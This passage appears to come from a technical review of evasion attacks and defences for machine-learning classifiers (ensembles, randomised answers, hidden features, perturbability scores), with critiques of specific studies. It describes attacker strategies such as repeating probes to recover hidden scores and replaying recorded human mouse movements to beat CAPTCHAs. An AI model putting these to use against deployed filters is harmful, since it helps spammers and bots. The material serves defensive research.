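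Other combinations are harder to probe. Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, studied combinations that use yes-or-no features and accept an input either when every member accepts it or when at least one does. They proved that finding a disguise that changes the input almost as little as possible can take exponentially many probes in the worst case. An attacker needs far fewer if the members share no features, because the methods for a single linear classifier can then be adapted.

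Suppose two filters must both accept an email, and both currently reject it. If the spammer makes a change that satisfies only the first filter, the second still rejects the email, so the spammer can't tell that the change helped. The members of a feature-bagged ensemble usually share features, so the easy case, in which each classifier uses separate features, doesn't apply to them. But majority voting is not one of the two rules that Stevens and Lowd studied, and the worst case may not be typical.

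Ensembles of decision trees can be hard to evade even for an attacker who knows the whole model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that finding any input with a positive total score is NP-complete. They showed that such an ensemble can encode Boolean satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold. Each of the m conditions becomes a tree that contributes 1 if the condition holds and −m if it fails. The total is m if all the conditions hold and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any fails, so finding an input with a positive score solves the satisfiability problem.

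This does little to protect a deployed classifier from indiscriminate attackers, who can start from any legitimate input they have. For example, the anchor points attack worked well against the random forest in Sethi and Kantardzic's earlier tests.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defences for image classifiers can combine into a strong one. They examined three combinations, two of which had parts designed to work together. An attacker who took the defences into account could fool all three with small changes to the images. This attacker knew much more than one who sees only accept or reject answers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that defences an attacker can beat separately will be hard to beat together.

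### A selective ensemble from 2026

Researchers are still developing ensembles to resist evasion. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, start with a trained classifier and turn it into an ensemble, which they call RESSAP, in four steps:

1. Score each feature's importance by shuffling its values and measuring how much accuracy drops. Score its robustness by adding a little noise and measuring how little accuracy changes. The sum of the two scores is the feature's "resilience".
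2. Build subsets of different sizes from the highest-ranked features. Half of the subsets use the resilience ranking, a quarter use importance and a quarter use robustness.
3. Add random noise to the training data and train one classifier on each subset.
4. For each input, pick about a third of the classifiers at random and add up their predicted probabilities.

The researchers tested RESSAP on 600 artificial examples with ten features. The attacker started from a malicious input and used a search method from Nelson and colleagues to look for the smallest change that would get it accepted. The table compares RESSAP with the original SVM and with versions that lack one component. The last column gives the share of cases in which the attacker needed more probes than against the original SVM.

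| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | More probes than the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% | 78.08% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% | 61.41% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.63% | 65.50% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% | 68.26% |

Attack success fell by about two thirds, and accuracy rose slightly. Feature selection made the largest difference. Without random answers, attack success was only about three percentage points higher.

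It is less clear why feature selection helped. The researchers' resilience score adds a feature's share of the total importance to its robustness, which is 1 minus its share of the total sensitivity to noise. A feature with 30% of the importance and 30% of the sensitivity therefore scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, and so does a feature with 5% of each. Because the ranking depends on the difference between the two shares, it can place a crucial feature level with a nearly irrelevant one. The subsets also overlap heavily, because the top feature in a ranking appears in every subset built from it. Random feature bagging spreads influence more widely.

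Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only artificial data and didn't compare RESSAP with other classifiers designed to resist attacks. Their attack method was also developed for classifiers whose accepted or rejected region is convex. An ensemble may have neither, so some attacks may have failed because the method was poorly suited to it. The researchers didn't test an indiscriminate attacker, who might do much better because they wouldn't need to stay close to the original input. Nor did they measure how closely the successful attacks resembled legitimate data.

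## Why random answers reveal more when a probe is repeated

A randomised ensemble may accept an input once and reject it the next time, whereas an ordinary feature-bagged ensemble always gives the same input the same answer. This randomness made little difference to attack success in the 2026 tests of RESSAP, but its benefits were much larger in earlier experiments.

### Two ways to randomise an answer

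The defender can answer with a randomly picked member of the ensemble or draw the answer from the members' votes, as Sethi and colleagues did in their experiment.

For a single probe, both methods give the same odds. If 40 of 50 members would accept an input, a randomly picked member accepts it with probability 0.8. To draw the answer from the votes, the defender picks a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the input if the number is below 0.8. (The worked example in Sethi and colleagues' paper has this rule backwards. It accepts the input only if the number is above 0.8, which happens one time in five.)

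Picking a member takes less computation, because the defender runs one classifier instead of 50. But if the defender picks again for every answer, an attacker can't tell the two methods apart.

Both methods lose some accuracy. A legitimate email with 45 of 50 votes always passes a majority vote, but a randomised ensemble blocks it one time in ten.

### Early evidence for randomising

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, explained the benefit of randomisation in terms of the attacker's costs. Suppose a spammer gains 5 from each email that gets through. A small change to the email costs 3 and gets it past filter A only, while a larger change costs 6 and gets it past both A and B. If the spammer knows that the defender is using A, the small change brings a profit of 2. If the defender picks A or B at random with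 equal probability, the small change works half the time and brings in 2.5 on average, which is less than it costs. The larger change costs more than the spammer can gain. The spammer therefore does best to leave the email unchanged, and the filter blocks it.

The researchers tested the idea on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that adds up the scores from 619 rules. They made 100 sets of weights for the rules by training a linear SVM on different random samples of 1,000 emails. The simulated attacker knew all 100 sets and could lower any rule's score, with effort measured by the size of the reduction. Without an attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% when the attacker knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when the attacker didn't.

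Hiding the choice removed almost half of the attack's effect, but the attacker had only one move and couldn't send probes. The defender also chose the weights once instead of for every email. An attacker who could probe this filter would only need to learn which of the 100 sets was in use. Seven yes-or-no answers can be enough, since they can distinguish up to 128 possibilities. The cost argument also assumes that the spammer pays for each email separately. A spammer who designs one disguise and sends it to thousands of people can profit even if half the copies fail.

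In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) condensed about 250,000 word features into 20 and trained one classifier on all 20. They then trained two more classifiers, each on a random set of ten features, and chose between these two at random for each input. The training data were 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam emails.

| Filter | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
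|---|---|---|
| One classifier with 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two classifiers with 10 features each, used at random | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The attack was a single shift in the feature values, calculated to cause as many errors as possible without becoming too large. This attacker didn't probe either. Colbaugh and colleagues describe the test as preliminary. They didn't try combining the two smaller classifiers without randomness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the random choice and how much from having two classifiers.

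*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) added randomness to random forests during both training and use. This also made them harder to evade in tests on intrusion and spam data.

### When randomising is the best choice

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when a defender with two classifiers should randomise. Suppose the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the defender uses classifier A with probability p and classifier B otherwise. A targeted attacker finds an input that fools one of them. If the defender happens to use the other one, the attack still works with probability 1 − Δ. An attack aimed at A therefore succeeds with probability

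p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ,

and an attack aimed at B succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker chooses whichever is higher. The defender can do no better than p = 1/2, where both equal 1 − Δ/2.

This protects little if the classifiers are accurate. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so Δ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong 3% of the time, Δ is at most 6%, and targeted attacks still succeed at least 97% of the time. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more and so protect better, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend them. They also point out that an attacker who can find an input that fools both classifiers will always succeed.

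Against attacks that Vorobeychik and Li call indiscriminate, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. In the simplest version of their model, the attack spoils a fixed share of inputs regardless of which classifier the defender uses. The defender can do well only on the rest, where the more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Sethi and colleagues cite Vorobeychik and Li's paper as evidence that randomness fails against indiscriminate probing, but the two papers use "indiscriminate" differently. Vorobeychik and Li's indiscriminate attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs without picking particular ones. An attacker who probes until an individual input gets through is closer to their targeted attacker, against whom they recommend randomising.

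Vorobeychik and Li also proved that an attacker's best copy of a randomised pair still disagrees with the defender's answers at a rate of Δ × min(p, 1 − p). If the two classifiers disagree on 6% of inputs (Δ = 6%) and each is used half the time (p = 1/2), this rate is 3%. That error may not mean the attacker is missing anything, because even an attacker who knew both classifiers perfectly would have the same error rate. Where the classifiers disagree, the answer is random, so any fixed prediction is wrong half the time.

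In their experiments with Enron emails, the researchers split the features between two classifiers and switched between them at random. This made copies less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender used more training data, because well-trained classifiers tend to agree. The attacker in these experiments didn't exploit the randomness. An attacker can do so by repeating probes to find the inputs whose answers vary, which are the ones the classifiers disagree on.

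### How repetition turns answers into a score

The toy model with ten yes-or-no features shows how much repetition can reveal. Suppose the defender uses the random-five rule, which requires five randomly picked features to be 1, but now picks a new set of five for every answer. There are 252 possible sets, and the more of an input's features are 1, the more of these sets accept it.

| Features that match the legitimate sample | Sets of five that accept the input | Chance of acceptance | Chance of five acceptances in a row |
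|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 126 | 50% | 3% |
| 8 | 56 | 22% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 21 | 8% | 0.0004% |
| 6 | 6 | 2% | Below 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4% | Below 0.0001% |
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The attacker learns no more from a single acceptance than when the five features are fixed. A random probe that passes once has a 1 in 32 chance of being the legitimate sample. But if the attacker submits the accepted probe four more times and it passes each time, the chance rises to 75%. After ten acceptances in a row, it is 99%.

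A majority vote shows only whether more than half of the members accept an input. With random answers, the acceptance rate over many repeats approximates the share of members that accept it. This gives the attacker a score much like the one Proofpoint's filter wrote into email headers, but measuring it takes extra probes.

Knowing how often an input passes makes it easier to improve an imperfect imitation. Suppose the attacker has an input with nine of its ten features right, which passes half the time. Correcting the wrong feature raises the acceptance rate to 100%, while changing any other feature lowers it to 22%. The attacker changes one feature at a time and submits each changed input repeatedly, moving on to the next change after the first failure and stopping when an input passes five times in a row. This takes fewer than 20 submissions on average. The chosen change is almost certainly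 right, because a wrong one passes five times in a row only about once in 1,800 attempts.

Random answers can reveal more than fixed ones. If the defender always uses the same five of ten features, probing can't reveal the legitimate values of the other five. But if the defender picks a new random set for each probe, all ten features affect some of the answers, and an attacker who keeps probing can learn all ten values.

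### How many repeats an attacker needs

If an input passes with probability p and the attacker submits it n times, the measured acceptance rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of the measured pass rate for an input that passes half the time is 22 percentage points after five submissions, 10 points after 25 and 5 points after 100, so five submissions are too few for an accurate score.

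But five submissions are more useful if the attacker only wants to discard doubtful inputs. The attacker keeps an input only if it is accepted every time. An input with a 50% chance of acceptance passes this test 3% of the time, but one with an 80% chance passes 33% of the time. Reducing that 33% to below 5% takes 14 submissions. The test also discards many good inputs. An input that 90% of the members accept is rejected at least once in five submissions 41% of the time. The attacker can usually tolerate this loss, because a modest number of anchor points is enough to generate many attack samples.

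An attacker can also use fewer probes by dropping an input after its first rejection. If each submission has a 0.5 probability of being accepted, the five-submission test then takes about 1.9 submissions on average.

### The 2018 experiment

Sethi and colleagues tested repetition on the five datasets they had used for the ordinary vote. The defender used the same kind of ensemble but drew each answer at random from its members' votes. They first ran the anchor points attack with an attacker who trusted each answer. Randomness reduced the effective attack rate (EAR) by 22.9% on average.

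They then simulated an attacker who submitted every probe five times and counted it as accepted only if it passed every time. This raised the EAR by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the EAR for the ensemble without randomness. If these are all percentage points, subtracting 16.7 from the original drop of 22.9 leaves 6.2, not 5.1. The researchers may have measured that drop relative to the single SVM, whose EAR differed from the ensemble's by about one point.

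Sethi and colleagues attribute the 22.9% drop to misleading answers during the explore phase. But some of the drop would have happened even if the attacker had learned just as much. If 40 of 50 members accept an attack sample, a majority vote lets it through every time, while a randomly drawn member accepts it only 80% of the time.

The attacker can also repeat probes instead of using the high-confidence filter, and so doesn't have to train any models. An input that keeps passing probably has nearly all of the members' votes. A defender's reference ensemble, trained on the same data, would probably agree about such inputs too, so the attacks would have a low adversarial margin density (AMD).

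Sethi and colleagues didn't test this, however. They report only the EAR for the randomised ensemble. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can evade the classifier despite its randomness, but not that the resulting attacks resemble legitimate data.

Repetition also has drawbacks for the attacker. If repeats count towards a limit of 1,000 probes, an attacker who submits each input five times can test only 200 different inputs. A defender may also notice someone sending identical inputs repeatedly. Sethi and colleagues accept that repetition makes the attack use more resources, but argue that a high EAR would make this worthwhile.

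### Retrying until an attack gets through

Some attackers can benefit from repeating an input even if they learn nothing from the answers. If 5 of 50 members accept a malicious input, a majority vote always blocks it. A randomised ensemble lets it through one time in ten, so an attacker who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be a poor result for a spammer, who would get only one copy in ten delivered, but an intruder may need to get in only once.

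In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that randomised defences are less secure in deployment than deterministic ones. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences that must withstand an attacker who knows the whole model.

With random answers, an input that most members accept no longer passes every time, but an attacker can usually get it through by trying again. For example, an input that 45 of 50 members accept has a 99% chance of passing at least once in two tries.

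### Giving a repeated input the same answer

A defender can respond by fixing the random choice for each input. The system could store its earlier answers, or calculate the choice from the input and a secret key. An attacker who submits the same input again then learns nothing new.

This works fairly well in the toy model, where there are few inputs to try. When the attacker has nine features right and is looking for the tenth, each of the nine harmful changes has a 22% chance of passing, so on average two of them pass as well as the right one. With fresh random answers, the attacker could expose those two by resubmitting them. With fixed answers, the attacker has to change other features as well and compare the results, which takes more probes and is less reliable.

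An attacker can easily make small changes to a real input, such as adding a space to an email or changing a mouse speed by a thousandth. Each variant gets a new random choice, but the members' votes probably stay the same. By submitting many variants, the attacker can measure the acceptance rate almost as well as by repeating one input.

The defender could ignore tiny differences, for example by rounding every feature to the nearest tenth before making the random choice. The attacker would then have to move a feature by a whole step to get a new choice. With the 26 features of the CAPTCHA data, an input has up to 52 neighbours that differ by one step in one feature. If one step hardly changes the votes, the attacker can estimate the original input's score from the acceptance rate among these neighbours, with a standard error of at most about seven percentage points. Larger steps would make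 the neighbours less alike and the estimate less accurate, but they would also let the attacker probe a single member over a wider area, because all inputs that round to the same values share the same random choice.

Many attackers wouldn't repeat an input. The anchor points attack, for example, adds noise to every feature, so its probes are almost always different. An attacker who trains a model on the answers to many nearby probes averages out much of the randomness, even if the defender always gives the same answer to a repeated input.

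Fixed answers also make a successful attack more reliable. An input that few members accept would fail most of the time if the choice of members were random on each query. If the fixed choice happens to include members that accept it, the input passes every time, and the attacker can reuse it until the defender blacklists it or changes the key.

### Random pairs of neural networks

Image recognition researchers have tested randomised ensembles against attackers who know the networks' parameters but can change an image only slightly. Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, under certain assumptions, a random mixture of two classifiers can resist attack better than a single classifier.

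Their method starts with a network trained on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. The defender then trains a second network on images designed to fool the first. For each input, the defender picks one of the two at random, choosing the first about 90% of the time. In tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this appeared to raise accuracy under attack by about 15 percentage points.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the improvement came from a weak test. The simulated attacker looked for changes that increased the average of the two networks' errors, measured on a continuous scale, and such a search can miss attacks that work. Suppose an attacker can fool network A by moving an input one unit to the left, or network B by moving it one unit up, and may move it one unit in total. The average of the two directions is a diagonal,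 and one unit along it moves the input only 0.71 units left and 0.71 units up, which fools neither network. Moving one unit left would have succeeded whenever the defender picked A.

The researchers designed an attack called ARC to avoid this problem. It goes through the networks one at a time, searching for a change that fools each one. It keeps a change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy, given the odds of picking each network, doesn't rise. The table shows the share of images classified correctly under attack.

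| Images | One robust network | Random pair, averaged attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| Small photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Small photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On all four datasets, the random pair seemed much better than the single network under the averaged attack but was worse under ARC. When the researchers varied the odds of picking each network, ARC did the least damage when the defender always used the robust network.

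A simple calculation would have cast doubt on the original CIFAR-10 result, which gave the pair's accuracy as 61.1% under the averaged attack. The robust network in the pair is the same as the single network in the table, which an attacker can fool on about 54% of images. The pair uses this network about 90% of the time. An attacker who targets only this network therefore causes errors at least 49% of the time, so the pair's accuracy under attack can't be above about 51%.

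Starting the averaged attack from several random points didn't make it stronger, though this usually helps an attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted attacks designed for the others about 87% of the time. With a random choice among the three, accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC. Different weaknesses didn't guarantee a strong random ensemble, because the attacker could still look for changes that fooled several networks at once.

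These results support Lucas and colleagues' other complaint, that randomness makes defences harder to evaluate. Lucas and colleagues present evidence that removing the randomness simplifies testing without weakening a defence that is truly robust.

### When a random pair is better than one network

Randomised ensembles of networks can still help under the right conditions, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each of two classifiers fail. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Choosing at random is better than using the stronger classifier alone if and only if

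P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The defender should then use each classifier half the time, and the attacker's success rate is (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. For example, suppose an attacker can fool the classifiers on 50% and 54% of inputs, and P is 10%. Choosing at random lowers the attacker's success rate to 47%. If P were only 3%, the defender should always use the stronger classifier.

The condition explains why Pinot and colleagues' pair did badly. An attacker could fool the robust network on about 54% of CIFAR-10 images and the other network on practically all of them. To meet the condition, P would have had to exceed 46%, which is unlikely because changes that fool one network often fool another. Even in the best case, the attacker's success rate would have fallen only from 54% to 50%.

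Dbouk and Shanbhag note that their result for two classifiers resembles Vorobeychik and Li's, although the attackers differ. In both cases, the defender should either split the inputs evenly between the classifiers or not randomise at all. With three classifiers, the best choice can also be to use one classifier half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

A randomised ensemble can never be easier to fool than its weakest member, which averaging the networks' scores doesn't guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that the attacker's success rate can't fall below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on, where ηᵢ is the success rate against the i-th strongest classifier alone. If an attacker can fool each of five classifiers on half of all inputs, randomising among them could therefore reduce the success rate to 10% at best.

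In practice, the gains were much smaller. The researchers' training method, BARRE, adds one network at a time and trains it on attacks against the whole random ensemble so far. On CIFAR-10, one small network classified 42.0% of images correctly under attack, and a random ensemble of five reached 47.4%. Five networks trained separately to resist attacks reached 45.8%, so much of the improvement came from having several robust networks.

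Choosing a network at random mainly saved computation. Averaging the scores of four larger networks gave 52.2% accuracy under attack, and a BARRE ensemble of the same size gave 52.1%. But the BARRE ensemble ran only one network per image, so it needed a quarter of the computation.

These figures assume that the attacker gets one attempt per image. The benefit of a random pair comes from the inputs counted in P, where each possible attack fools only one of the two classifiers. If the defender picks either classifier with equal probability each time, such an attack works half the time on the first attempt. An attacker who can submit the same image five times succeeds at least once 97% of the time, which removes nearly all of the benefit.

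## Keeping informative features out of the deployed model

Sethi and colleagues propose leaving some informative features out of the deployed model, so that attackers can't learn from its answers how much those features matter. Tight boundaries, votes and random answers all leave the informative features in the model, where a patient attacker can probe them.

### How the defender hides a feature

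The proposal amounts to five steps:

1. Divide the informative features into a group to deploy and a group to hide.
2. Delete the hidden features from the training data and train the deployed model on the rest.
3. Go on collecting every feature from users, so that nobody outside notices a difference.
4. When an input arrives, cut off its hidden features and classify what remains.
5. Keep the full training data for recognising attacks and retraining later.

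The deployed model's answer depends only on the features it uses, so changing only the hidden features never changes the answer. To an attacker, a hidden feature therefore looks the same as one that doesn't matter. This is why Sethi and colleagues say that "no amount of probing" will reveal a hidden feature's importance.

In the two-feature example, where the only legitimate sample is (1,1), the defender could deploy "X1 = 1" instead of "X1 or X2". The attacker then learns that X1 must be 1 but learns nothing about X2. An attacker who picks X2 at random will send (1,0) half the time. No legitimate input has those values, so the defender can later block these attacks by also requiring X2 = 1.

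Hiding informative features is meant to leave the defender with a way to tell successful attacks from legitimate traffic afterwards. It doesn't stop attacks from getting in, and Sethi and colleagues state that it has no direct benefit against the start of an attack.

### The experiment with half the features hidden

Sethi and colleagues tested the idea on the five datasets they had used for the feature-bagged ensemble. They removed a random half of the features and trained 50 linear SVMs, each on a random half of the remaining features. Then they ran the high-confidence attack, in which the attacker keeps only accepted probes that look legitimate on many features at once. They also trained a second model on the hidden features alone and checked how many of the attacks it would have accepted. AMD is again the share of successful attacks on which a reference ensemble disagrees strongly.

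| Dataset | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half hidden | AMD, all features | AMD, half hidden | Attacks accepted by the hidden-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.172 | 67% |
| CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.562 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.648 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.517 | 32% |

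The effective attack rate (EAR) was 0.99 on every dataset with half the features hidden, so nearly all the attacks still got through. It had been 0.98 or higher with all the features, which left almost no room for it to rise, so the experiment can't show whether hiding features makes evasion easier. Hiding them may well help targeted attackers, who then have fewer features to disguise. Zhang and colleagues mention an early finding that using fewer features can make a classifier less secure against evasion.

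On digits 1 and 7, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, about ten times as many mistakes. Sethi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal because it was never more than 4.6 percentage points, but few operators of a spam filter would consider such an increase in errors marginal.

AMD rose on all five datasets, by 0.28 on average. On four of them, hiding informative features restored more than half of the disagreement that the high-confidence filter had removed. It restored less on the CAPTCHA data, where the ensemble still disagreed strongly about fewer than one in ten successful attacks.

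The model trained on hidden features rejected between 33% and 68% of the attacks. The simulated attacker got no feedback on these features, so these rates probably measure how readily the model accepts arbitrary values rather than anything the attacker learned. The 67% rate for the artificial data is surprisingly high, because the two classes lie symmetrically around the middle of each feature's range, so random values should pass about half the time. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

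### How many features to hide

The experiment tested only one case, in which half the features were hidden. The toy model with ten yes-or-no features suggests that the share hidden matters a good deal. The assumption here is that the attacker gets every deployed feature right and picks the hidden ones at random. The reference ensemble again has one member for each set of five features, so its members disagree strongly only about inputs that match the legitimate sample on four, five or six features.

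| Hidden features, out of ten | Attacks that match every hidden feature by luck | Attacks that cause strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 34.4% |

With five hidden features, the toy model gives an AMD of 0.19, close to the 0.172 that Sethi and colleagues measured on their artificial data, which also had ten features. With three hidden features, seven attacks in eight get at least one of them wrong, but the ensemble never disagrees strongly because the seven correct features outvote the others.

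A model that uses only the hidden features avoids this problem. A majority vote among three hidden features would reject half of the attacks. A defender who can hide only a few features therefore needs a separate model for them.

### The dispute over Kerckhoffs's principle

Sethi and colleagues argue that hiding features doesn't break Kerckhoffs's principle against relying on secrecy, partly because "All features are included in the classification model". This doesn't fit their experiment, in which they deleted half the features before training and removed them from every probe. They also say that hiding everything about the features and the model would ideally give complete security but would violate the principle, and they don't say how much a defender can hide without violating it.

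Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a clearer test in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as with an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any of it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can find by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

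Hiding features involves two secrets, and each fails one of the conditions. The first is which features the defender has hidden. It is easy to replace, since there are more than ten million ways to choose half of the CAPTCHA data's 26 features. But an attacker can extract most of it by taking inputs near the boundary and changing one feature at a time. Features that never affect the answer are either hidden or irrelevant. Replacing the secret also exposes more features, because attackers can probe any feature that the defender moves into the deployed model. Once the defender has swapped one half for the other, attackers have had a chance to probe all 26.

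The other secret is what legitimate inputs look like on the hidden features, such as how long people take to click. The model's answers don't reveal this directly, but if attackers learn it, the defender can't change it, because it depends on how legitimate users behave.

### An attacker who knows about the hiding

Carlini and colleagues also argue that testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is unjustified. The attacker in the hiding experiment didn't know about the defence. The high-confidence filter was a response to ensembles, and Sethi and colleagues didn't adapt it to a defender who leaves features out.

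An attacker may know that the defender hides some features but not which ones. This uncertainty protects the defender very little, because the attacker can imitate legitimate values on irrelevant features too. Doing so wastes some effort but can't cause a rejection, since the deployed model ignores those features.

Suppose that five of the toy model's ten features never affect an answer, three of them hidden and two irrelevant. An attacker who guesses all five values at random gets the three hidden ones right one time in eight. Knowing which three are hidden wouldn't improve those odds, because the attacker still wouldn't know their legitimate values.

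The feature names matter more when imitation takes a lot of effort. A malware author who has to rewrite part of a program to change each feature would save a lot of work by knowing which changes to skip.

### Copying a legitimate input

Attackers can also find legitimate values without probing. The operator of a bot can record a person passing the mouse-movement test and replay the recording, without knowing what the features are. The recording will have human values for mouse speed, click time and anything else the defender computes from the movements, including any hidden features.

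A defender would soon notice the same recording arriving thousands of times, so the attacker has to vary it. The ordinary anchor points attack would spoil the copy by adding noise to every feature. A better-informed attacker would vary only the features that probing shows to affect the classifier's output, and leave the rest as recorded. An attacker with several recordings could also blend them, so that the hidden features differ from one attack to the next but still lie between real values.

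Hiding features helps much less when an attacker can do harm with a copy of a legitimate input, as a bot can with copied mouse movements. Copying is less useful to a spammer, because a copied newsletter has all the right features but doesn't advertise the spammer's product, and any text the spammer changes may disturb a hidden feature. The 2018 experiment didn't test either case, because its attacker's probes and attack samples were lists of numbers, not real mouse movements or messages.

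### Correlated features

Correlation can also reveal hidden features. Suppose a CAPTCHA asks users to move the mouse 400 pixels to a button and records two features, average speed and travel time. People move at about 500 pixels per second and take 0.8 seconds, while a simple bot moves at 4,000 and takes 0.1 seconds.

The defender includes speed in the deployed model and hides travel time. The bot's operator probes the model, learns that speeds between 100 and 900 pass, and chooses 500. The bot now takes 0.8 seconds to reach the button, as a person would, so the operator has matched the hidden feature without thinking about it.

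Most links between features are looser than this. If two features follow a joint normal distribution among legitimate users, with correlation r, then knowing one of them reduces the standard deviation of the other from σ to

σ√(1 − r²).

If a hidden feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and a correlation of 0.9 with a deployed feature, an attacker who knows the relationship can predict the hidden feature with an error whose standard deviation is 0.09 seconds. With a correlation of 0.5, the error's standard deviation is 0.17 seconds, which is hardly better than knowing nothing about the individual user. The attacker still has to learn the relationship from another source, such as recordings, because the classifier's answers don't reveal it.

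A defender should therefore hide features that have little connection with the deployed ones. The experiment instead chose half the features at random. The simulated attacker also added noise to each feature separately, so it could combine a speed of 500 pixels per second with a travel time of 0.1 seconds, which is impossible for a real bot moving 400 pixels. A real bot's hidden features would have changed along with its deployed ones, so the AMD figures may overstate how much hiding helps against attackers who send real inputs.

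*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about secret features in general: attackers may be able to change them indirectly or find substitutes for them. For example, someone who posts fake tweets to alter a prediction system's word counts also alters its tweet count.

### Public data and similar products

Some defenders train on public data. The phishing data in the hiding experiment came from a public repository, so an attacker could download it and find the legitimate values of all 46 features. Leaving half of those features out of the deployed model would not hide them from that attacker.

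If one company hides a feature that a competitor deploys, an attacker can probe the competitor's product to learn how important the feature is and which values pass. An older version of the defender's own product could serve the same purpose. Hiding features is more promising for defenders with private data. Suciu and colleagues give the example of malware detectors, which may rely on samples that outsiders don't have.

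### Secret features that affect the answers

Security companies already keep some features secret, but they generally leave those features in the model. According to Suciu and colleagues, a malware detector may combine known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with secret ones, such as a reputation score for the file.

They tested how much such secrecy hinders an attacker, using a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker trained a copy of the network without the outer pixels of each image and used it to prepare disguised images. The missing pixels were 32% of the features in one test and 62% in another.

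| What the attacker lacked | Success on the attacker's copy | Success on the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features | 86% | 7% |

The attacker's own tests did not reveal the failure. Success on the real network also fell, but less, to between 10% and 20%, when the attacker knew all the features but had a different network design or less suitable training data. Each figure comes from only 100 attacks with a single method, so the difference between 3% and 7% means little.

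This attacker never probed the real network. An attacker who did could discover that the outer pixels mattered, because they affected the network's answers. The choice between the two kinds of secrecy therefore depends on whether attackers can probe the model. Keeping secret features in the model stops more attacks by people who can't probe it, but leaving them out reveals less to people who can.

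### Keeping only features that are hard to change

A defender doesn't need to hide a feature that the attacker can't change. Suciu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the digit network but could alter only part of each image. This restriction helped only when it was severe. The attack success rate was 4% when the attacker could alter 18% of the image, 34% when they could alter 41%, and the full 80% when they could alter 62%.

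To find suitable features for detecting network intrusions, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, rate how easily an attacker can change each feature while the attack still works. The score is the geometric mean of five components:

PS = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅)^(1/5).

- s₁ is 0 if changing the feature would break the connection or the attack, as with the destination address, and 1 otherwise.
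- s₂ rises from 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature to 1 for a feature with more than 255 possible values.
- s₃ is 0.5 + 0.5/2^c, where c is the number of other features that correlate with this one.
- s₄ is 0 if the attacker can't reach the feature even indirectly, as with some properties of the server's replies. It is 0.5 if the attacker can reach it only through several other features, and 1 if access is easier.
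- s₅ is 0.5 if the attacker would have to alter the whole connection, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

If any component is zero, the score is zero. A feature with one component at 0.5 and the rest at 1 scores 0.87, which still puts it in the most changeable class.

Correlation between features lowers this score because changing one feature also changes the others, perhaps in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. But correlation can help the attacker when some features are hidden, because correcting a visible feature may also correct a hidden one.

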